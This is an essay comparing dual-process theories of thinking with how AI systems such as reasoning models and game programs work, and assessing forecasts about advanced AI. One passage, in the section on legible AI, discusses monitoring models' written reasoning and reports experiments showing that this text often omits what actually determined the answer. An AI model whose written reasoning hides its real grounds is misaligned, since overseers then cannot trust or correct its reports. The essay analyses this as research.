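Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, compare two ways of choosing an action. In model-free control, an animal or program stores a number for each action that sums up how much reward to expect from it. In model-based control, it uses its knowledge of what leads to what, and works out the consequences of each action when it has to choose. (The "model" here is a model of the world, and has nothing to do with language models.)

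Suppose pressing a lever gets a rat a food pellet nine times out of ten, and a pellet is worth 1. A model-based rat works out that pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A model-free rat has stored only the 0.9. Both press the lever, so watching them doesn't show which is which. The experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing, for instance by pairing them with illness. The model-based rat gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 and stops pressing, while the model-free rat still has 0.9 stored and keeps pressing. The lever delivers no food during this test, so that the rats can't learn anything new about it.

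Real rats do both. After moderate training they press less once the food has lost its value, but after long training on one lever they keep pressing. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the change even after long training. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain about an action's value. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so the brain should rely on it early in training or when experience is spread over several actions. But each step of looking ahead adds error. Stored values take more experience to learn, but using them then takes almost no computation. The simulations reproduced the general pattern in the rats, though Daw and colleagues didn't try to match the exact figures.

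This test has a big advantage over the usual signs of fast and slow thinking because it doesn't depend on response times, feelings of effort or anybody's account of their reasons. Researchers can use it on a machine by changing what counts as success and checking whether the machine adapts without more training.

*Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) found that model-based control, which psychologists often assume is slow and effortful, needn't be. In the task, people chose between two abstract pictures. Each picture led to its own second pair of pictures 70% of the time and to the other's pair 30% of the time, and a choice from the second pair could win money. Suppose someone picks one picture, lands on the less likely pair and wins. A model-free player will tend to pick the same picture again because it paid off,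 while a model-based player will tend to switch because the other picture is more likely to lead back to the pair that paid.

In the experiment by Economides and colleagues, doing a number task at the same time made people less model-based on the first day. A second group practised for two days without the number task, and when it was added on the third day, it had no detectable effect on how model-based they were. These people were planning, but they passed the usual test for automatic thinking. One of several explanations Economides and colleagues suggest is that practised players planned at the end of each round and stored the result for the next. If so, they were reusing computation that was only seconds old.

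Researchers also disagree about how much the distinction explains. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) shows that the standard task for separating the two strategies doesn't contain the trade-off between accuracy and effort that theorists assume. Someone who doesn't plan in that task may therefore be sensibly saving effort. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) argues for studying the components of learning and decision-making instead of sorting behaviour into two classes.

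### Knowledge in rules and knowledge in patterns

*Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) distinguishes implicit from explicit processes mainly by the form that knowledge takes, and states that the distinction is not based on speed. Explicit knowledge consists of symbols and rules, like the beginner's rule for a German verb ending. Implicit knowledge is spread across many units of a neural network, and whoever has it usually can't put it into words.

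Clarion, Sun's computer model of the mind, has one subsystem for action, one for reasoning and memory, one for motivation, and one that regulates the other three. Each has an explicit level on top of an implicit one. Knowledge can move between the levels in both directions, so Clarion can extract a rule from a skill it has practised, or gradually turn a rule it keeps applying into a skill.

Sun thinks that language models correspond to the implicit level. He proposes a version of Clarion called Clarion_L, in which language models would serve as that level and symbolic rules would remain at the level above. He argues that language models, like human intuition, pick up statistical patterns from long experience and often don't follow rules strictly. He also says they have no step-by-step control over their inferences, but he doesn't discuss reasoning models, which can write down a rule, apply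 it and check the result. Reasoning models are hard to place in Clarion because their rules are explicit in the text they write, but the network that applies those rules is the kind of system Sun calls implicit.

Sun accepts that larger models might one day handle all symbolic reasoning. He recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never beat the best chess players because computers lacked intuition, but that the chess computer Deep Blue won mostly by brute force. Sun would still keep the rules in a separate component so that people could inspect and control them. This engineering argument is reasonable whether or not language models are intuitive.

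Sarah Constantin's essay *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, which she labels speculative, separates four distinctions that people tend to conflate. Thought can be effortful or effortless, explicit or implicit, and aware or unaware. The fourth distinction is between acting on something, as a potter shapes clay, and going along with it, as a cook uses a mixer in the ways its designer intended. Her examples show that the first three differ from one another. A pianist can play a familiar piece with complete focus and no effort. Mountain climbing takes effort but not much systematic thought. Some blind people can say where a light is much more often than chance would predict, while sincerely reporting that they see nothing.

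Constantin believes that in people, effortful attention requires awareness and systematic thought usually requires effort. She concluded that the machine-learning systems of the time, which she took to be unaware, probably wouldn't be very good at reasoning, though she said she didn't know whether the human pattern had to hold in principle. She may have been right about those systems, but language models have since become good at many kinds of reasoning, and nobody has shown that they are aware of anything.

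### Components that the two systems share

If System 1 and System 2 were separate mechanisms, a detailed model of the mind should have a place for each. In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) looked for those places in the Common Model, an outline of the mind that combines features of several earlier computer models. It has five components: perception, action, working memory, declarative memory (for facts) and procedural memory (for how to do things). In its simplest form, procedural memory is a set of if-then rules. When the contents of working memory match the "if" part of a rule, the rule fires, which takes about 50 milliseconds.

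Conway-Smith and West conclude that the features of System 1 and System 2 lie on a spectrum, and that System 2 is built on top of System 1. A person who has a rule for the situation acts on it immediately, which looks like System 1, while a person without one has to retrieve facts and work with them, which looks like System 2. But retrieving a fact also requires a rule to fire, so System 2 depends on procedural memory too. System 1 also needs working memory, because rules respond to what is in it.

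They suggest that effort might depend on how many times rules fire. Remembering that 2 + 2 is 4 takes very few firings, while working out 17 × 16 takes many. At 50 milliseconds each, 40 firings would take two seconds, so the harder problem would also take longer. But they think System 1 can be effortful too. Their example is a tired student at a conference who is nervous about nodding off and struggles to stay awake, without ever putting the instruction to stay awake into words.

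The claim about working memory conflicts with Evans and Stanovich, who define Type 2 processes as the ones that need it. However, the Common Model requires working memory for nearly everything by design, so the claim isn't independent evidence against their definition. The two sides may also mean different things by "working memory". In the Common Model, it holds whatever the rules are currently responding to, while the psychologists' experiments study a limited store that people can overload by memorising digits. A person may use the first all the time and the second only for hard sums. If so, Evans and Stanovich could keep their definition but would have to say which kind of working memory they mean.

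### People and AI together

Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, object to sharp contrasts between people and machines, such as the one between genuine understanding and mere pattern matching. Drawing on 363 articles, they argue that both kinds of cognition rely on statistics, association and approximation, and that both are prone to biases and distorted memories. In their view, sceptics often compare AI with an idealised human who reasons far more logically than real people do. But they accept that people and machines differ in embodiment, intentionality and conscious experience.

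The point about idealised humans is a good one, and the experiments on stockings and on the bat and ball support it. But this is a narrative review, and one of its stated aims is to argue that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike", so the number of articles doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The similarity is also very general. Two systems can both rely on statistics even if one takes 96 steps and the other a million, so the review is little help in predicting which of them will get a long sum right.

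Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, keep the two systems and add System 3, the artificial cognition that people draw on when they make decisions. They define it as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic (responsive to its user and surroundings). Their Tri-System Theory predicts that people will often adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender".

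They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the test that made the bat-and-ball problem famous. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. These participants consulted it more than half the time. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer did not remove the effect.

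These results matter for anyone who relies on AI advice, but "System 3" describes how a person uses a machine, not how the machine computes. A chatbot that answers immediately and one that reasons for a minute are both System 3. The results may not be specific to machines, since people might defer just as readily to a confident friend who was sometimes wrong. An experiment with a human adviser who gave the same answers would show how much of the surrender depends on the adviser being artificial.

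### Six cases on four scales

The table compares six cases by serial depth (how many steps must happen in sequence), how much they reuse earlier learning, how much control they have over when to stop, and whether they state their steps. The entries are rough judgements. For people, serial depth means the steps they would notice, since nobody knows how many steps their brains take.

| | Serial depth | Reused learning | Control over when to stop | Steps stated? |
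|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person recalling 17 × 24 | Low | Nearly all, including the answer | Little | No |
| Person working it out | Moderate | Some: tables and a method | High | Usually |
| Chess master's glance | Low | Nearly all, as familiar patterns | Little | Rarely |
| Language model answering directly | Fixed for each token by its layers | High | None within a pass | No |
| Reasoning model | High; grows with the text | High | Some, up to a limit | Yes, perhaps incompletely |
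| Game program with search | High; grows with the search | Varies; high in AlphaGo | Often little, because of a time limit | No, but it can list moves |

Most people would call the woman's recalled answer, the chess master's glance and the language model's direct answer System 1, but the three would not extend equally well to new problems. The woman who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 can't answer 17 × 26 from memory. The chess master can usually judge a position she has never seen, as long as it resembles ones she knows. The language model could resemble either of them, depending on whether it stored the product or calculated it.

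The neighbour's working-out, the reasoning model and the game program would all count as System 2, but they differ greatly in what they offer a person who wants to check their answers. The neighbour can give two partial products. The reasoning model can give a page of argument, which may leave out what decided the answer. The game program can list thousands of sequences of moves, but the list is hardly a reason that another player could learn from.

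The cases also differ in how they respond to a change of goal. In one variant of chess, a player wins by losing all her pieces. The moves that attract a master at first glance would be the wrong ones. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would need only the new rule for winning. If it also used trained networks to judge positions, as AlphaGo did in Go, those networks would misjudge them until they were retrained. Such a program therefore has something in common with the master as well as with the neighbour, and calling it "System 2" obscures its similarity to the master.

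The labels also separate cases that belong together. A language model answering directly and a reasoning model may be the same network with one setting changed. Calling them System 1 and System 2 suggests a second mechanism where there may only be more forward passes. The same difficulty arises with people, as the practised players in Economides's experiment count as deliberate if the test is planning, but as intuitive if the test is whether a second task interferes.

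### The case for two words

Two words are much easier to use than four scales, particularly when some of the scales can't be measured well. There is no agreed way, for example, to measure how much of a chess master's judgement is reused learning. Shaw and Nave call the distinction between two systems "simplistic" but say that it explains a wide range of findings. Conway-Smith and West think it captures something about how thinking feels. They add that even if human minds don't have two separate systems, engineers might find a machine that does easier to design, though it might be less flexible.

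A rough label is good enough when the features it covers change together. They mostly do when a user turns on reasoning in a single language model, because this increases serial depth and adds written steps without changing what the model has learned. A user deciding whether to turn it on for a long sum needs only the labels "fast" and "slow". A teacher doesn't need four scales either to tell pupils to distrust their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and the advice is sound even though some first answers are right.

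The labels are much less useful for comparing different kinds of system, or for judging how a system will respond when circumstances change. Suppose a hospital has two programs that can each recommend a drug in under a second, and one of the drugs turns out to be dangerous. One program has stored a recommendation for each type of patient, and will go on recommending the drug until someone retrains it. The other works out the likely effects of each drug for each patient, so it will stop recommending the dangerous one as soon as someone enters the new risk.

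## Predictions about advanced AI that rest on the two labels

The hospital could not tell from the labels "fast" and "slow" which of its two programs will go on recommending the dangerous drug. Yet people have used the two labels to make much bolder forecasts about what computers would never do and what very advanced AI would be like. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Most also rest on another premise, usually about computers, so a forecast can fail even if the distinction behind it is sound.

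### Machines without intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the American research institute RAND. The report begins with Pascal's remark that in some matters we must see the answer "at one glance, and not by a process of reasoning".

Dreyfus's main example is a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works out what would happen if, say, he pushed a pawn or the bishop retreated. Dreyfus calls noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working out the moves "counting out". He thinks the player zeroes in because cues from all over the board stay at the edge of his awareness and make one area look worth examining. He doubts that zeroing in is just rapid, unconscious counting. If unconscious counting were good enough to find the rook, he asks,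 why wouldn't it carry on until it found the best move, and if it weren't, why would it help to do the same thing slowly and consciously?

These questions may have an answer that Dreyfus didn't consider. A process with a fixed number of steps, like a language model's forward pass, might spot an undefended rook but be unable to follow a long exchange of pieces, so it would make sense for a slower process to take over then. But the fixed-step process would still differ from counting out, which is what Dreyfus wanted to show.

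Dreyfus thought computers could count out but not zero in, so he expected them to succeed at games like nim and checkers, where a program can calculate far enough ahead, and to fail at everyday activities such as understanding language, guessing riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns. Chess and Go lay in between. They have exact rules, but possible lines of play multiply so fast that he thought playing well required "global intuition" as well as calculation.

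In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program he had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, and it won mostly by searching through possible moves, at up to about 200 million positions a second. Its win suggests that a fast enough computer can play chess well without much intuition, even though people may need it.

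Go has too many possible positions for a program to play well by search alone. AlphaGo combines search with trained neural networks, which is close to Dreyfus's own account of how people play chess. The networks zero in on promising moves, and the search counts out what could follow from them. Neural networks now also recognise faces in poor photographs, translate between languages and solve riddles, all of which Dreyfus thought impossible on digital computers.

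Dreyfus's mistake was to assume that a digital computer can use only explicit, unambiguous items, so that a programmer would have to define "danger" before a chess program could take account of it. He argues well that such a definition would be circular, since whether a piece is in danger depends partly on whether a player can force mate, which depends in turn on which pieces are in danger. But nobody has to write the definition for a neural network. Every multiplication in the network follows an exact rule, yet no single number has to stand for danger, and training adjusts all the numbers together until the program plays well. Dreyfus quotes the engineer Claude Shannon, who thought such problems might require a new type of computer whose separate components didn't have "simple, easily described functions", but an ordinary computer running a neural network turned out to be close enough.

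Dreyfus's distinction therefore does well on the fourth test, prediction, because he used it to anticipate the two main parts of a strong Go program half a century early. His forecast failed because of the claims about computers that he added to the distinction.

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accept that neural networks escape the objection to rules, and suggest that networks may even show that people behave intelligently without a theory of the world. Their new doubt is about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases of the same type alike, and what people count as the same type depends on their needs, bodies and culture. According to a catalogue summary of the brothers' book *Mind Over Machine* (1986), computers will never replicate human intuition, but a device might have humanlike intelligence if it had a body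 and a society more or less like ours. Language models have no bodies, yet they extend many examples to new cases in ways that people find reasonable, perhaps because they learned from text by people who had bodies. The brothers' doubt now looks too strong, at least for written language.

More recent critics in this tradition have changed the objection again. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that deep learning avoids the problems of rule-based systems, but objects that a transformer calculates what is relevant from the closeness of vectors "rather than *caring* about it". That may well be true, but the objection doesn't specify any task at which a transformer should fail, so a model's performance can't count for or against it.

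### Networks with nothing but intuition

The Dreyfus brothers also mentioned that neural networks had trouble solving problems in steps, which had become a common complaint by 2019. That year Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning (DL, the training of neural networks with many layers), gave the talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at a leading machine-learning conference (Bengio, 2019). One slide matched "Current DL" with System 1, described as intuitive, fast and unconscious, and "Future DL" with System 2, described as slow, logical and sequential. Bengio also asked whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough.

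In the abstract of the talk, Bengio wrote that attention mechanisms and progress in reinforcement learning were opening the way to "novel deep architectures and training frameworks" for System 2 tasks, so he wasn't predicting that deep learning would fail. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which he wrote with Anirudh Goyal, proposes assumptions that engineers could build into networks to help them reason. One is that people can generally put the concepts they consciously reason with into words.

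In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) describes language models as performing "approximate retrieval", meaning they reconstruct a likely answer word by word from patterns in their training text. He calls them a "pseudo System 1". He also proposed a test that makes retrieval harder without making the problem itself harder. His group replaced the names of the objects and actions in block-stacking puzzles with unrelated words. The new names don't affect a program that plans from the rules, but GPT-4's performance collapsed.

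*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) cites a similar result for coded messages in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models decoded some shifts accurately but could not decode others. Someone who understands how to move letters back 13 places can also move them back 8, so the models had probably learned common cases rather than the method. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, also doubted that language models could plan. In 2022 he proposed a machine with a reactive mode and a separate planning mode that would use a model of the world.

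Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Kambhampati's group soon tested an early version of it on the renamed block puzzles. It solved about 53% of them, while no ordinary language model had solved even 5%. It solved about 98% of the same kind of puzzle with the usual names, so wording still affected it far more than it should affect a reasoner that works only from the rules. But written steps had helped on a test that Kambhampati designed to rule out retrieval.

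Scores on other hard tests rose too. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, language models that answered directly scored zero, and reasoning models scored in single figures. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

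Bengio was arguably right. Networks that answered at once needed a second way of working, and they improved greatly when engineers used reinforcement learning, one of the tools he had named, to train them to write at length before answering. His idea about concepts that people can put into words also fits quite well, since the models reason in words.

One could also say that nothing new was needed, because the same kind of network operates in both modes. DeepSeek-R1, whose design is public, has the same architecture as the ordinary language model its developers trained it from. Companies keep the designs of their newest models secret, so outsiders cannot be sure that this is true of all of them.

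Both are right about part of the forecast. Bengio expected new architectures and new training, and the training seems to have mattered more. His use of the labels passes the fourth test reasonably well, because the labels picked out tasks that the networks of 2019 did badly and that more steps would help with. But the premise that a system lacking a way of thinking must also lack a component failed. Kambhampati and LeCun held that premise more firmly than Bengio did.

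Some writers still describe language models as they were before 2024. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) associates language models with intuition and programming with reasoning, and repeats Bengio's distinction as though networks still lacked System 2 abilities. *A Dialectic Pipeline*, from January 2026, says that language models do not deliberate, at least so far. LeCun's current position is harder to refute. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he still said in September 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. That claim covers far more than mathematics, so solving every problem in FrontierMath would not be enough to settle it.

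Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, offer an explanation of why better scores don't end such disputes. Researchers who think of intelligence as one universal capacity see rising scores as progress towards it, while those who think of it as many separate capacities, each tied to its context, see only evidence that engineers have got better at those tests. This seems right, and it makes Kambhampati's renamed puzzles more valuable, because he said in advance what a system that only retrieved answers would get wrong, so a supporter and a critic could both learn something from the result.

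### A mind that sees everything at once

The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't imply that a machine would see answers without reasoning in steps, though people sometimes imagine this. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an intellect could take a trillion steps to reach every answer. The idea that it would take none is closer to Aquinas's angels, or to Kainz's comparison of fast computers with them.

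A puzzle from cryptography shows what is wrong with the idea. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner looked for a way to lock a message so that nobody could read it until a certain amount of time had passed. The person who sets the puzzle chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *n*. The solver starts with a number *a*, squares it, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder. She then squares the remainder and does the same again, *t* times in all. The final remainder,

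*a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a million computers would be little faster than one.

Someone who knows *p* and *q* can take a shortcut by dividing 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), keeping the remainder *r*, and calculating *a*^*r* mod *n*. Suppose *n* is 77, *a* is 2 and *t* is 10. Squaring repeatedly modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ (1,024) by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16.

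The results here repeat every four squarings, so a good learner might find another shortcut. With suitable primes hundreds of digits long, the results would take far too long to repeat for that shortcut to help. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, and a large enough quantum computer could find the factors. But no one has published a general method that lets an ordinary computer skip the squarings without knowing the factors.

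In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind that required nearly 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computation. A machine a thousand times faster than his would still have done every squaring in turn, but it would have finished in about 31 hours, which an onlooker might find miraculous.

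Learning provides shortcuts when many problems share a structure that a network can discover once and use again. This works for judging Go positions and, as Deng's model showed, for multiplication. It probably also works for much of what doctors learn from seeing patients, since one case of measles is a good guide to the next. The squaring puzzle is different because solving a million puzzles with other primes is not known to help with a new one. A superintelligence might find shortcuts that people have missed, perhaps even for this puzzle, but calling a system superintelligent does not guarantee that every problem has one.

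No superintelligence exists, so nobody can check the forecast directly. The recent gains in mathematics give it little support, because they came partly from models that take more steps. The problem is the label "intuitive", which describes only the mind, although whether a question needs many steps also depends on the question.

### Wise or legible

Pascal says that perceptive people often judge rightly without being able to set out their principles in order. If advanced AI resembled them, it would be wise but unable to justify its judgements. A government with such an adviser could either take its advice on trust or ignore the best advice available. That would be a reason not to make AI "wise" in this sense. But if advanced AI reasons in steps, someone relying on the labels would predict the opposite, that people will be able to read and correct its reasoning.

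Reasoning models made the second forecast look plausible, but AI developers are cautious about it. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended that developers monitor what models write as they reason, but called the opportunity to do so "fragile". They warned that further training could make the text less informative and that models with new designs might reason without text. The forecast also assumes that the written steps include whatever determined the answer, but the experiments with planted hints show that they often omit it.

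The two forecasts can also be true of the same piece of advice. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote a passage from *Mind Over Machine* about a chess master who can't immediately see where an opportunity will lead. The master "puts calculation in the service of intuition", meaning he works through a sequence of moves and then judges the resulting position intuitively. Someone could write down all the moves and still not know why the master liked the final position.

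Advice about public policy often has the same form. Suppose a model advises a minister not to build a dam. It explains that the river floods about once in ten years, that the dam would cost more than the damage it prevented, and that local opposition would probably delay the work by three years. The minister's staff can check the flood records and the costs. But the three-year estimate may rest on many partly similar cases in the model's training text, and if the staff ask for the reason behind it, the model may be able to give only a plausible reason, which may not be the one that produced the estimate.

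The minister could still trust the estimate if the model had often been right about such delays. People accept a chess program's moves without reasons because the program wins, and it can play thousands of games in a day. A record of good advice on dams would take decades to build, and by then the model would be obsolete. The minister therefore needs reasons more than the chess player does, whether the model's thinking is intuitive or discursive.

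The two labels do badly on the fourth test when used to make predictions about advanced AI, because they lead to opposite forecasts for a system that does both kinds of thinking. Another problem is that the forecast of legible AI treats a system's written steps as a full account of its reasons. It is still unknown whether any AI will become wise in Pascal's sense.

### How knowledge and reasoning improve each other

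We can also base predictions on how a system improves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems). In an AI system, we could measure crystallised intelligence by how well it does with very little computation, such as one forward pass, and fluid intelligence by how much better it does with more computation.

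The two parts resemble System 1 and System 2, and the prediction depends on each part improving the other, as happened when AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. The process should work best where the system can check whether a new result is right. A game of Go has a winner, a computer can check a formal proof, and tests can check a program. Business strategy and advice on dams give slower and more ambiguous feedback, so progress there should be slower.

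The rise in mathematics scores fits this prediction, but models have also improved at many tasks without clear answers, and AlphaGo had made the idea familiar before the scores rose. A better test would compare two subjects that are about equally common in training text but differ in how easily a computer can check the answers.

The same reasoning suggests that fast answers will keep improving as training stores more of a system's conclusions. An immediate answer from a later model might then be better than an hour of reasoning by an earlier one, though people who associate "fast" with "crude" would doubt it. Reasoning can't entirely replace knowledge. A brilliant reasoner that had read nothing written since 1600 would not know about antibiotics, and would have to do many experiments to discover them.

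The two parts are hard to separate cleanly because people and machines both reason with concepts they have already learned. The approach is also little help in predicting which mistakes a system will make.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel focus mainly on those mistakes. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that no single scale can measure intelligence without arbitrary choices. One formula for combining a system's scores on different tasks might produce 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might produce a very different number.

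They call an intelligence "familiar" or "strange" depending on how closely it resembles ours. It can be familiar outwardly, in how it behaves, without being familiar inwardly, in how it works. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence people have encountered so far. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. They also expect even the most capable systems to fail occasionally at tasks that look obvious.

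One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is a network that mistook a slightly altered picture of a lion for a library. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks making such mistakes were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the networks never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre error nor a high score on an IQ test settles whether a system is highly intelligent.

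On this view, the two labels are risky because they can lead people to expect human patterns of error. Some models have shown such patterns. For example, davinci-003 fell for the same trick questions as people. But on riddles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were worse at checking a solution than at finding one, which is the reverse of the human pattern. Anyone who expected checking to be the easier task would have trusted the models' checking too much.

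The view's weakness is that it doesn't predict which obvious tasks a system will fail. Almost any odd mistake would fit it, and a system that has made none might not have been given the right question yet. Researchers could make the prediction more precise by giving people and a series of models the same large set of questions, and measuring how closely the questions each model gets wrong match those people find hard. If the match became closer as the models improved, AI would be growing more familiar, at least outwardly. Researchers could also check whether scores on very different tasks rise together from one model to the next. The more they do, the less information researchers would lose by rating models on a single scale.

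Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, which is a related problem for anyone who thinks there are many kinds of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid this problem because their definition still allows systems to be more or less general.

The warning about single errors is sound, but it concerns how much credit a system deserves. A clinic that uses a classifier to sort X-rays needs to know how often the classifier will miss a fracture, and which fractures it will miss. If the classifier fails on images that no radiologist would find difficult, the clinic can't predict these misses by asking its radiologists which images are hard. It has to test the classifier on a large number of X-rays like the ones it will sort.
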